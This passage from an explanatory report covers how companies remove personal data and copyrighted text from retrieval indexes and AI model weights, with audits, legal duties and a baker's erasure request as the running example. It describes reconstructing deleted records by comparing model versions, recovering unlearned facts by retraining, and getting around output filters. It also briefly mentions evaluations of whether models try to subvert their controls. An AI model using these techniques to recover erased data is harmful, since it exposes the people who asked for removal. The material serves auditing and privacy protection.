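To replay a training run, an auditor must see the data and repeat the work. A zero-knowledge proof instead lets the operator prove that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the inputs, and the auditor only has to check the proof.

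*zkUnlearner* (2025) applies this to retraining. The operator expresses training as an arithmetic circuit, a long chain of additions and multiplications. After a removal request, the operator retrains without the data and generates a proof for the new run. A mask marks what the computation must leave out, which can be a whole class of items. The scheme also aims to resist the kind of forgery that earlier proofs allowed.

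The cost is the main obstacle. Training a model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes roughly

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 7 × 10²³

arithmetic operations, and proving an operation takes far more work than performing it. *ZK-APEX* (2025) considers proofs of full retraining impractical, and notes that generating proofs takes a lot of time and memory even for smaller computations. It therefore proves an approximate method instead. In its setting, a provider wants to remove a class of information from a model that a client has already adapted to private data, and the client proves that it applied the required change.

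A proof of removal shows that someone ran the agreed procedure. If that procedure only suppresses knowledge, as many approximate methods seem to, the proof doesn't show that the knowledge was removed. Special processors can instead run the retraining in a sealed area and sign a statement of what they ran. This takes less computation, but the auditor has to trust the processor's manufacturer. In either case, the company can still keep the old weights on another disk, and the training data it used may contain the same fact in a different document.

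### What a before-and-after comparison gives away

An auditor would naturally like to compare the model before and after the removal, but the same comparison can expose what the company removed. The reason is easiest to see in a linear model, where removing one record x shifts the weights by approximately

w_after − w_before ≈ c · H⁻¹x

Here c is a single number and H is the curvature of the training loss. Anyone with both versions and a good estimate of H can multiply the difference between them by H to get a multiple of the record.

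For larger models, Sarmasarkar and colleagues cite two studies (Chen et al., 2021; Bertran et al., 2024) that used the difference between an original and an unlearned model to infer or reconstruct deleted samples. They also describe TAPE, an audit tool that trains a network to reconstruct data from this difference. Improving such a tool for auditors also makes it more useful to anyone trying to recover the deleted data.

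If the company publishes a new version of its model in which one local name has become much less likely, anyone who compares it with the old version can tell who complained. Even exact retraining doesn't prevent this, because the old version still reflects the item. Open weights make the problem worse because old copies stay in circulation. An index has a milder form of the problem. If the company publishes the full list of hashes for each snapshot, anyone who kept the old newspaper article can hash its passages and see when those hashes disappeared from the list.

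The company can reduce the exposure by releasing removals in large batches, mixed with ordinary updates, and by publishing only the root of each index snapshot. An auditor who needs both versions of the model should examine them under a duty of confidentiality.

### The access each check requires

| Check | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Deletion log and item counts | The operator's records |
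| Exhaustive search of the index | Every passage and embedding, and the removed text |
| Proof of absence from a snapshot | The root, the removed passage and the live service |
| Leak test of the weights | The model without retrieval, filters or hidden instructions |
| Membership inference | Token probabilities, plus the training code and data for the strong version |
| Canaries | A chance to add data before training, then ordinary questions |
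| Retraining on related facts | The weights |
| Replay of a training log | All the logged weights, data and code, and enough compute to repeat the steps |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The proof and a commitment to the data |
| Before-and-after comparison | Both versions of the model |

The public can do little of this through a chat window. Outsiders can test an open-weight model as thoroughly as they like, but they usually lack the training data and the log. For a closed model, they need the developer's cooperation, and two developers began offering more of it in late 2026.

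Anthropic announced "employee-like" access for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026). According to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture.

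OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November and names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Depending on the assessment, they can see model checkpoints, source code, and training and evaluation data, according to the announcement as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). An auditor would need much the same material to check whether knowledge had been removed from a model's weights.

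None of OpenAI's four assessments covers the removal of knowledge. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four areas, all concerned with whether models try to subvert the controls on them. METR will examine misbehaviour and monitoring, and Goodfire will analyse models' internals during training. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Anthropic describes METR's task as risk assessment, which could include a claim that a model lacks hazardous knowledge if Anthropic relied on that claim as a safeguard. It would hardly cover an erasure request or a publisher's complaint.

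The terms still show what an inside audit of a removal might look like. Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Under these terms, an auditor might learn from an engineer that an old set of weights still exists and be unable to publish that.

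Redaction is another limit. METR could share its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to disclose the redactions. An audit of the baker's erasure would also have to withhold evidence, though for a better reason, since publishing it would publish the name. The baker would have to rely on the auditor's word, so the evidence should include the auditor's independence and a list of what they were not allowed to see.

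### A checklist of evidence

For the index, the company should be able to produce:

- the keys of the removed passages, the searches that found them, and a "not found" result for each key
- item counts before and after, reconciled with additions from the crawler
- the results of an exhaustive similarity search, with a note of who read the closest matches
- the root of the snapshot in service, proofs of absence, and proofs that passages retrieved by live test questions belong to that snapshot
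- confirmation that the physical cleanup has run, and the results of searching caches, agent memories and a restored backup for planted passages
- the date of the last repeat search, which should be later than the last crawl

For the weights:

- a hash of the exact file in service, including any quantised version
- the forget set, code, settings and random seeds, with a log that an auditor can replay or a proof that they can check
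- closed-book leak tests, with the number of questions, how the company chose them and the resulting upper bound
- separate results from adaptive questioning and from retraining on related facts, alongside the same tests on a model that never had the knowledge, if one exists
- canary results, if anyone planted canaries before training
- a list of the earlier versions that still exist and of who can reach them
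- the auditor's name, access and funding, and every redaction that affected a conclusion

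## Reversing a removal

When a removal turns out to be a mistake, the company will want to undo it without making it possible for users, or a stranger with a copy of its model, to undo removals too. This is fairly easy with a retrieval index, because the company can add a document back in minutes, while a user can only paste in a copy they already have. It is harder with model weights, because going back to an old version restores too much, and anyone who has the new version can often recover removed knowledge by retraining it a little.

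| What the company has done | Can the company reverse it? | Can others? |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden a passage behind a filter | Yes, at once | Only through a search path that lacks the filter |
| Erased a passage and every copy | Only if the document survives elsewhere | Only if they have the document |
| Unlearned in a closed model, old weights kept | Yes, but later removals come undone too | To some extent, with persistent questions |
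| Unlearned in a closed model, old weights destroyed | Only by training on the material again | To some extent, with persistent questions |
| Unlearned in a model with public weights | Yes | Yes, by retraining it or using an older copy |

### When material has to come back

A removal may need to be reversed because a publisher's agent named the wrong book, or because someone with no rights in the book posed as the publisher. A newspaper may correct an article that confused two people. The biosecurity reviewer may have flagged fifty passages, thirty of which turn out to contain only first-year virology.

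US copyright law lets people appeal a removal. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, online services avoid liability for their users' infringement if they act promptly on takedown notices. The person whose material was removed can then send a counter-notice. YouTube restores the video unless the claimant shows within 10 business days that they have started a court action. According to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*, 10,698 claims reached this last stage that year, and fewer than 1% of them led to a lawsuit.

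The company could copy this procedure whether or not the law covers its index, but it would catch fewer errors. A YouTube uploader notices when a video disappears, but a writer whose article was crawled may never have known it was in the index, and so won't complain when it is removed. The company therefore has to look for its own mistakes, for instance by having a second person review a random sample of removals.

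### How often removal requests are faulty

For *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Urban, Karaganis and Schofield had law students check a random sample from 108 million takedown requests, most of them to Google's web search. Nearly 30% were of questionable validity. That category includes requests that might hold up on closer inspection, such as the one in fourteen that raised a question of fair use. A firmer measure of invalid requests is the one in 25 that targeted material different from the work in the complaint.

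Requests to Google's image search looked worse, with 70% raising serious questions. But one person had sent 53% of all the image search requests, and those were all probably invalid. Excluding them, the share raising serious questions is about (70 − 53) / 47, or 36%. Automation is only part of the problem. Karaganis told TorrentFreak, in *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are "Questionable"*, that human senders made more errors on average than bots, and that the volume of automated notices had made proper human review difficult or impossible.

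YouTube's figures for the second half of 2023 suggest that the share of abusive or invalid removal requests depends a good deal on who can send them. YouTube judged 6.2% of requests sent through its public web form abusive and another 6.5% invalid. Among requests sent through a form restricted to selected rightsholders, it found almost no abuse and 1.3% were invalid.

YouTube's automatic system, Content ID, compares uploads with files that rightsholders supply. In 2025 uploaders disputed 0.51% of about 2.5 billion claims and won 67% of those disputes, so they overturned roughly 8.7 million claims, or 0.35% of the total. That share is a poor measure of the error rate. It could be too high because YouTube counts a dispute as won if the claimant doesn't answer within 30 days. It could also miss many errors, since EFF, a digital rights group, argues that many creators don't dispute claims because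 they fear losing their channels.

Requests to restore material need checking too. YouTube forwarded only 21% of the counter-notices it received in late 2023. It rejects those that lack required details or give a reason with no legal basis, such as "I gave credit to the copyright owner".

Privacy requests are harder to score. Google's *Requests to delist content under European privacy law* covers requests from people who want pages removed from searches for their names. By February 2025 Google had reviewed about 5.9 million web addresses and refused to delist 48.7%. It refused some because they were duplicates or had technical problems, and others because it judged that the public interest outweighed the request, so a refusal doesn't show the request was faulty. Google also weighs the person's role in public life, which can change. It kept eleven pages about a Bulgarian politician in its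 results because of the politician's current position. If the baker later ran for mayor, the company might have to reconsider the article.

These numbers come from interested parties. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2021) cautions that many researchers who study takedowns particularly want to protect free expression, and Google helped fund Urban and colleagues' work, though they report that it had no say in the research. But search engines accept nearly all copyright requests. Microsoft reports that Bing accepted 99.71% of about 255 million addresses in copyright requests that met its formal requirements in the first half of 2026. If the reviewer's company complied just as readily with 200 notices a year, and those notices resembled the ones from 2016, about 8 would name the wrong material and up to 60 would be open to question. None of these rates applies to the reviewer's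 hazard flags, which come from inside the company.

### Keeping a way back

Soft deletion hides a passage but keeps its text, so the company can restore it from its own storage. This suits a doubtful takedown notice, but it does not work for the baker because the text has not been erased.

A retention period limits the conflict by setting a date for final deletion. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explains that when a user deletes a ChatGPT conversation, it leaves their account immediately and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. That is long enough to correct a mistake but too short for some appeals. YouTube gives the example of an uploader who disputes a 30 November claim on 1 April, three months after a 30-day period would have ended. The company could set the period by type of request, allowing a few days for the baker's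 data and perhaps six months for a disputed copyright notice.

A sealed archive has no fixed end date. The company moves the material out of the live system, lets a few named people open it, and records each visit. This works for the virology papers because the reviewer only wants to restrict who can read them. It doesn't resolve the baker's objection, which is that the data exists at all.

If the company encrypts the material, it can split the key k into two shares,

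k = k₁ ⊕ k₂

where k₁ is random, ⊕ compares the two shares bit by bit, and neither share alone reveals anything about k. If the company holds one share and an outside lawyer the other, restoring the material takes both of them, while destroying either share (and every copy of it) makes it unreadable for good. Until then, the encrypted text is only another soft-deleted item. Chakraborttii and colleagues' warning about keys that remain readable on disk applies here as well.

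Often the company does not need to keep a copy of what it removes, because the publisher still has the book or the newspaper still has the article. The company can erase the passages completely and keep a document number, which it can use to fetch the material again if the removal proves wrong. This fails only for material that has disappeared everywhere else.

Restoring a document takes more than copying it back:

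1. Fetch the current version, since the source may have corrected it.
2. Check it against all other removals. A newspaper article that returns after a mistaken copyright notice may also name the baker.
3. Take it off the list that stops the crawler from adding it.
4. Cut it into passages, compute embeddings with the model now in use, and lift any filter.
5. Clear cached answers that relied on its absence, then confirm with test questions that the search finds it.

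Loading an old backup of the whole index would be quicker, but it would also bring back everything removed since.

### Going back to earlier weights

As a simple equivalent of soft deletion for weights, the company saves a checkpoint, a copy of the current weights, before each removal. To undo the latest removal, it loads the last checkpoint. Each checkpoint of a model with 8 billion weights takes up 32 gigabytes, so twelve take up 384 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk.

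Undoing an earlier one is much harder. Call the original weights θ₀. Each removal changes the weights it finds:

θₖ = θₖ₋₁ + Δₖ

Suppose the company removed the virology first, the book second and the baker's name third, and the reviewer then withdraws the hazard flag on the virology. Loading the original weights, θ₀, restores all three. Subtracting the virology update, Δ₁, from the current weights leaves θ₀ + Δ₂ + Δ₃, but the unlearning method calculated Δ₂ and Δ₃ for a model that had already lost the virology. Without Δ₁, these updates may no longer suppress the book or the name, and they may damage something else.

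The safer course is to return to θ₀ and run the second and third removals again. In general, undoing removal j out of n takes n − j new runs. If every removal is equally likely to be the mistaken one, the average is (n − 1) / 2 runs, or 5.5 for twelve removals. These runs take little compute, but the company must test the resulting model again.

The data is a greater difficulty, because the company needs the forget set to remove the baker's name again, and that set contains the name. So the company can undo the virology removal cleanly only if it has kept, or can collect again, the personal data it promised to erase.

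Instead of restoring an old checkpoint, the company could train the current model on the wrongly removed papers. This relearning would probably succeed quickly because unlearning tends to leave much of the knowledge in place. But Deeb and Roger's tests showed that it can also bring back other removed facts, so the company would have to repeat its leak tests for every other removal before releasing the retrained model.

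A developer that removed documents by mistake may only need to put them back in the index, without changing the weights. The assistant can then read them, unless unlearning has damaged its ability to use such text, a problem Peng and colleagues often observed. Designs with separate parts avoid the problem of order, because a developer that has detached a FlexOlmo expert or a customer's adapter can reattach it without disturbing the others.

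A kept checkpoint still contains the removed knowledge, and so does a detached expert. Saving only the difference Δ₁ is no safer, because anyone with θ₁ can subtract it and get θ₀ back. A sealed archive can hold each document under its own deadline, but θ₀ contains the virology, the book and the baker's name together. If the company destroys θ₀ to delete the baker's name, it loses the quick way to restore the virology. When the removals have different deadlines, the company has to destroy the checkpoint by the earliest one.

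Destroying old checkpoints protects only the knowledge the company added in fine-tuning, because anyone can still download the original open-weight model. If the company has published its fine-tuned weights, it can ask hosting sites to take the files down, but it can't delete copies people have already downloaded.

### A court order that forbade deletion

An operator may also lose the right to delete data. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to build their AI systems, and other publishers joined the litigation. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence. In January 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona T. Wang refused to order OpenAI to keep all the logs, and asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI had still not committed to doing so by 13 May, when Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright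 Infringement Litigation*, ordered it to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even where a user had requested deletion or a privacy law required it.

The order turned OpenAI's deletions into soft deletions. It covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and most business use through the API. OpenAI moved the data to a separate store that only a small legal and security team could access. It also appealed, objecting in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025) that the order disregarded its users' privacy decisions. District Judge Sidney Stein left the order in place on 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports the reasoning that the court could infer some users would want to delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

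The two sides ended the dispute by agreement. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), signed in October, lifted the general duty to preserve chat logs as of 26 September, 136 days after it began. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved, except for chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to continue saving logs from accounts linked to web domains that the publishers had named. If a user in Ohio had deleted a chat that July, OpenAI therefore still had to keep it after the general duty ended.

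In January 2026 the court upheld orders for OpenAI to hand over 20 million chats with identifying details removed (National Law Review, *When Chats Become Evidence*, 2026), and OpenAI complied. In July the publishers asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of deleting logs and of hiding for two years that it had tools to search them (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). As of early November, the court had not ruled on the central copyright question (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

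The preservation order concerned chat logs, but an index or a checkpoint can be evidence too. The agreement did not change OpenAI's duties under Rule 37(e) of the federal court rules. That rule lets a US court penalise a party that loses electronic evidence it should have kept for a lawsuit, and the duty to keep evidence can begin before anyone sues. A publisher's angry takedown demand may be enough to trigger it. If the company responds by immediately erasing the book's passages, its query logs and its old weights, it could be destroying evidence in the case against it. It should take the book out of service at once, move the relevant copies to a sealed store, and record which lawsuit each copy is for, so that deletion can resume when the duty to keep them ends.

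Recording where data comes from also helps. OpenAI could drop the European chats only because it could tell them apart from the rest. Customers with a zero-data-retention agreement were never affected, because OpenAI had not stored their chats and had nothing to preserve.

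## Erasing and correcting personal data

Unlike the publisher and the reviewer, the baker is entitled under the GDPR to an answer, normally within a month. European data protection authorities largely agree on what the company has to do with its index, but they disagree about whether the model contains personal data at all and how much an operator has to spend on removing it.

### Articles 16, 17 and 19

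The GDPR places its duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. Under Article 16, people can have a controller correct inaccurate data about them. Under Article 17, they can have it erase their data on any of six grounds:

- the controller no longer needs the data for their original purpose
- the person withdraws consent and the controller has no other legal basis
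- the person successfully objects to the use of the data
- the controller has used the data unlawfully
- another law requires the erasure
- the controller collected the data through an online service offered to a child, on the basis of consent

A controller can refuse to erase personal data if it needs the data for freedom of expression and information, a legal duty or public task, public health, archiving or research, or legal claims. When a controller does erase or correct data, Article 19 requires it to notify everyone to whom it disclosed the data, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

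The baker never gave consent, so an objection is the most likely route. The company probably relies on its "legitimate interest", a legal basis that needs no consent, but people can object on grounds relating to their situation. The company must then stop using the data unless it can show compelling reasons to continue. Such reasons would be hard to find for a private person's bankruptcy in 2009.

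Many organisations handle erasure requests badly. In 2025, 32 data protection authorities examined how organisations deal with erasure. *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national authorities together, reports the results. Seventeen authorities criticised missing, incomplete or rarely reviewed procedures. Half raised concerns about backups, which many organisations left out of erasure without giving a reason. Several found organisations that claimed to have anonymised data but had only masked part of it. Some online newspapers and similar outlets refused requests by citing freedom of expression, but had no record of how they had weighed it against privacy. Only 764 of the nearly 8,000 organisations contacted replied, so handling may be worse overall than these results suggest.

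### How far Google Spain applies to an index

In 1998 a Spanish newspaper, *La Vanguardia*, printed notices of a property auction to recover Mario Costeja González's social security debts. More than ten years later, a Google search for his name still led to the notices. In *Google Spain* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice held that a search engine may have to remove such links from its results for a person's name, even if the page was published lawfully and remains online. *(De)-Indexing and the Right to be Forgotten* (Vilella and Ruffo, 2025) traces the "right to be forgotten" to this case.

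The company therefore can't just refer the baker to the newspaper. Like Google, it has its own duties, and the court doubted that a search engine could claim the exemption for journalism. But a retrieval index differs from a list of links in two relevant ways.

The company stores the article's text, so if Article 17 applies, it has to erase that copy, not just hide it. Only the assistant's live web search closely resembles the situation in *Google Spain*.

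Second, the judgment covers only searches for a person's name. A search engine that had complied fully could still show the article to a user who asks who owned the bakery on Mill Street. The assistant would go further and state the name in its answer. Removal that covered only questions containing the baker's name would not prevent this harm.

The court was also concerned that searching for a person's name gives users a structured overview of that person's life. An assistant that combines the article, the trade register and the court notice writes that overview itself, which strengthens the baker's case.

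CNIL, the French data protection authority, accepts in its guidance *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) that people can exercise their rights over a RAG knowledge base. Whoever added the knowledge base to the system must handle the requests, so a company that builds its own index is responsible for them, not the model's developer.

### Whether a model contains personal data

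In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued that a language model stores no personal data. The argument in the Hamburg DPA's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) runs roughly as follows:

1. A model processes text as tokens. The name Mia Müller becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and none of these fragments describes anyone.
2. The weights capture how tokens relate, for instance that "ller" often follows "Mü". That is a pattern in German, not information about Mia Müller.
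3. The Court of Justice has treated IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers as personal data because they can point to a particular person. Tokens and the relations between them do not.
4. Researchers have extracted training text from models, but typically with targeted attacks. The law counts only lawful means of identification that take proportionate effort, and these attacks may fail on both points.

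On this view, people cannot demand that a company erase their data from a model, but they can still demand access, correction and erasure for the system's inputs, its outputs and the data it retrieves from a database.

A text file can contain a biography even though its individual letters don't describe anyone, because the information lies in how they are arranged. The reasoning in the first two steps would wrongly rule this out. The fourth step fits some models better than others. If the company's assistant names the baker in reply to an ordinary question with retrieval off, no attack is needed to extract the name. Hamburg is right, though, that a single correct answer doesn't prove memorisation.

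Five months later, the EDPB took a different view in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). It held that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and that information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection. Authorities should therefore decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. A model qualifies only if, for every person in the training data, there is an insignificant probability that someone could extract their data directly from the model and an insignificant probability that someone could obtain it through queries, intentionally or not. The assessment covers all the means anyone is reasonably likely to use.

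That test is hard to pass for a model with public weights, because an unknown number of people can try any method on it. The EDPB accepts that a model only employees can access may need less testing. CNIL follows the same approach and considers that large language models trained on public sources generally contain personal data.

Under either view, the company has to stop the assistant from naming the baker, so the short-term measures are similar. The views differ more in their consequences for the model itself. If the weights contain personal data, sharing the weights discloses that data, Article 19 applies, and an authority can act against the model. The EDPB states that authorities may order a developer that used data unlawfully to erase part or all of a dataset, or even the model, if that is proportionate. It also expects a company that deploys someone else's model to check whether the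 developer trained it lawfully. The Hamburg DPA attributes unlawful training to the developer alone.

### Finding one person in a model

Before erasing anything, the company has to find out what the model holds about the baker. *Models in the dark* (Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) stresses that searching the training data isn't enough, because a model may not have memorised the article.

Two provisions limit how far the company has to look. Under Article 11, a controller that doesn't need to identify people is not obliged to collect or keep extra information just to comply with the GDPR. Under Article 12(2), it can refuse a request if it demonstrates that it can't identify the person. Grasshoff and colleagues read Article 11 as banning the processing of extra information for this purpose, but its wording only removes the obligation.

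CNIL accepts that a controller generally can't find everything a model has memorised about someone without that person's help. Grasshoff and colleagues warn that reading this too broadly could let controllers refuse almost any request. CNIL's guidance reduces that risk by letting people supply the missing information. A developer can ask them for the prompts that revealed their data, and should have its own list of test prompts to run.

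So the baker could send in the bakery question and the assistant's reply, and the company could then hardly claim not to know whom the request concerns. The company would still need to repeat the question with retrieval off. If the tests find nothing but can't rule out memorisation, CNIL recommends telling the person so.

### Whether Article 17 can require retraining

If the model does name the baker, the baker may be entitled to have it fully retrained. Juliussen and others, quoted by Grasshoff and colleagues, argued in 2023 that Article 17 can entitle a person to full retraining because no other method has been proved to guarantee removal. Sharded training also gives exact removal, but only if the developer planned for it, so their claim about other methods holds for nearly every language model in use.

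CNIL also considers retraining the most effective method, but allows a controller to refuse it when the cost is disproportionate. It weighs the sensitivity of the data and the risk to the person against the expense and difficulty for the controller. In one example from its guidance, a public figure asks the developer of a large language model to erase their data, and the developer may in principle refuse because retraining is so expensive. In another, an insurance customer discovers that a model reveals the financial settlement of their claim, and the controller must in principle offer a solution. The baker's case resembles the first example because the model is expensive to retrain, and the second because the baker is a private individual and the information concerns their finances.

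Article 17 gives Juliussen and others some support, because cost is not among its five exceptions. The article mentions cost only in the duty to inform other controllers about data that the controller has made public. CNIL takes cost into account by treating most erasure requests as objections, which involve weighing the two sides' interests. That reasoning is less convincing when the original processing was unlawful, because unlawful processing is a separate ground for erasure that involves no such weighing. Even then, the EDPB lets authorities consider technical and financial feasibility when they choose what to order.

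A rough calculation shows why the dispute matters. Training a model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10²³ operations. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, retraining costs

7 × 10²³ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) × $2 ≈ $1 million

One request could hardly justify that expense, but a thousand requests handled in one run would cost about $1,000 each. CNIL explicitly allows controllers to retrain periodically and handle several requests together. A controller has one month to respond and can take two more months for complex or numerous requests if it informs the person. If the next retraining falls after this deadline, CNIL suggests filtering the model's outputs until then.

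It also accepts filters as a lasting substitute when retraining is disproportionate, provided the controller shows that people can't circumvent them. It prefers general rules, such as detecting and replacing personal names in answers, to a blacklist of people who have objected, because a blacklist can reveal who objected. For example, if the assistant discusses every bankrupt baker in town except one, users can guess that the missing baker is on the list.

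Grasshoff and colleagues are more sceptical of filters, which users have repeatedly got around. They consider unlearning the best feasible approach today, even though it leaves traces and affects accuracy. Deeb and Roger easily recovered facts from pretraining, so the company should not describe approximate unlearning to the baker as erasure. CNIL also warns that as unlearning methods improve, controllers may have to grant requests they can now refuse.

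### Correcting false statements

The assistant may also name the wrong person as the bankrupt owner. That person can invoke Article 16 even if every document in the index and the training data is accurate, because the error is in the system's output. CNIL gives particular weight to cases where a model wrongly attributes a crime to someone or presents them as dead.

In the index, the company can replace a faulty passage with a corrected version from the source. If the newspaper confused two people and won't correct the article, the company can delete the passage or attach a note that the search always returns with it. Grasshoff and colleagues describe correcting the weights as unlearning the false statement and then training on the true one. Model editing could replace one with the other directly, but in this case the correct answer is the baker's name. The company would satisfy one person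 by strengthening information that another wants removed, so it is better to make the assistant decline the question.

### Derived models that a request never reaches

Other companies often download a developer's model, fine-tune it, merge it with other models and pass on the result. Grasshoff and colleagues call these derivatives "models in the dark", after a Persian expression for unseen contributors. Each derivative may contain the same personal data as the original, and the person concerned usually doesn't know the derivative exists. Companies in the chain typically know only their immediate suppliers and customers.

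What a controller has to do after erasing data depends on how it distributed the model:

- If it only offers the model as a service, it updates its own copy.
- If it gave the model to particular recipients, Article 19 requires it to inform them. CNIL also expects it to supply the updated version and, if necessary, oblige them by contract to use only that one.
- If it published the model, Article 17(2) requires reasonable steps to inform other controllers, given the available technology and the cost. No similar duty exists for corrections.

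The share of recipients who get a notice falls quickly along such a chain. If each company forwards a notice to half of those it supplied, the notice has about a 6% chance (0.5⁴) of reaching a model four steps down. For a published model, notifying everyone who downloaded it is already nearly impossible. Grasshoff and colleagues note that Meta's Llama models have had more than a billion downloads. They suggest building in an update mechanism like the one for ordinary software, but nobody can force the holder of an open-weight model to install an update. An update also wouldn't fit a model whose weights have since changed, and comparing the old and new versions could reveal whom the update was meant to protect.

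The company's own assistant is also a derived model. If the baker complains to the original developer, the company may never hear of it. If the baker complains to the company, Article 19 covers only those who received data from the company, not the original developer. The company can at least tell the baker where the model came from, which CNIL counts among the information people can request.

### A pending change to the GDPR

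The European Commission proposed amending the GDPR in November 2025, as part of a package that Rijo (2026) describes in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They would add an Article 88bis, letting companies develop and run AI on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) points out that many developers already rely on this basis, though its legality is disputed. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the member states would keep the existing definition of personal data, so the argument between Hamburg and the EDPB would remain unresolved.

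The campaign group noyb considers the change far more radical, arguing in *EU Member States approve “digital expropriation” of Europeans for AI companies* (2026) that almost any use of personal data would become lawful as long as it involved AI. If noyb is right, people would find it harder to demand erasure on the ground that their data was used unlawfully. The baker's route would still be available, because the draft refers to the existing right to object. noyb acknowledges this but dismisses it as no new safeguard.

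None of this is law yet. KIberblick expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, and the institutions then have to negotiate a common text.

### Deletion orders and AB 1008 in the United States

In the United States, the most drastic remedy, deleting models as well as data, has come from a regulator rather than from individual requests. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has required it in several settlements. Everalbum, a photo storage app, had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. Its 2021 settlement required it to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, had to destroy algorithms built on data it had collected from children without their parents' consent.

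The FTC's 2023 settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid required the company to delete the images from its face recognition system and the algorithms developed from them, and to tell third parties to do the same. The notice to third parties resembles the duty to inform recipients in Article 19. All three cases involved products with a fairly narrow purpose, so they are weak evidence of whether the FTC would make a developer destroy a general language model over a small part of its training data.

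California's AB 1008, in force since January 2025, amended the state's privacy act to say that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems capable of outputting it. This definition depends on what a system can output, so it avoids Hamburg's question of what a token means. But the law doesn't specify how to delete information from a model.

It would also do little for the baker. California's right to deletion covers information that a business collected from the person making the request, and the company took the name from a newspaper. The act also excludes much publicly available information, including information from widely distributed media. The baker's request could therefore fail in California even though it could succeed in Hamburg.

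### The baker's request, layer by layer

In this example, the GDPR applies and the request arrives on 1 March. The company acknowledges it and asks for proof of identity only if it reasonably doubts who sent the request. Within a few days it hides the article, the register entry and the court notice behind a filter while it decides. It records why it finds the baker's objection stronger than its own interest in keeping the material. The registry may have a legal duty to publish the entry, but that duty doesn't automatically extend to a company that copied it.

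The company should erase the baker's data by 1 April from all three documents, along with the old embeddings, cached answers and agents' notes. In the article, deleting the whole paragraph is safer than redacting the name. The company has to keep a small record of the request, partly to stop the crawler from re-adding the text, but it should store this record where the assistant can't retrieve it.

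To test the model, the company turns retrieval off and runs the baker's prompts and some of its own. If the baker's name appears, the company installs a filter that withholds private people's names from answers about debts and bankruptcies. If the company fine-tuned the model on its newspaper archive, it can remove the article from the training data and fine-tune again from the original weights. This may take until 1 June, and the company has to explain the delay to the baker by 1 April.

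| Where the data is | What the company can promise | By when |
|---|---|---|
| Live index, caches and agents' notes | Erasure of every copy it has found | 1 April |
| Backups | Expiry on a stated date, and a repeat of the erasure if it restores one earlier | The date it gives the baker |
| The assistant's answers | A filter, tested with the baker's prompts | 1 April |
| Its own fine-tuning | A new version trained without the article | 1 June |
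| The original model's weights | The test results and the developer's name, but not erasure | 1 April |
| Copies it has passed on | Notice to every recipient it can identify | As soon as it has erased the data |
| The newspaper's website and other people's models | Nothing, because it doesn't control them | – |

In its reply, the company can say which documents it erased, that the assistant no longer gives the baker's name in the company's tests, and that the underlying model may still contain the name. It should not say that it has deleted all the baker's data. A dissatisfied baker can complain to a data protection authority or go to court, and the company must tell them so when it refuses any part of the request.

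## Copyright claims against indexes and against models

The publisher can object both to the book in the company's index and to any of its text that the model has memorised. The index stores the book's text, so the only real dispute there is whether the company may keep it. Lawyers disagree about whether the weights contain a copy at all. In November 2025, an English court and a German court reached opposite results within a week of each other.

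### Notice and takedown

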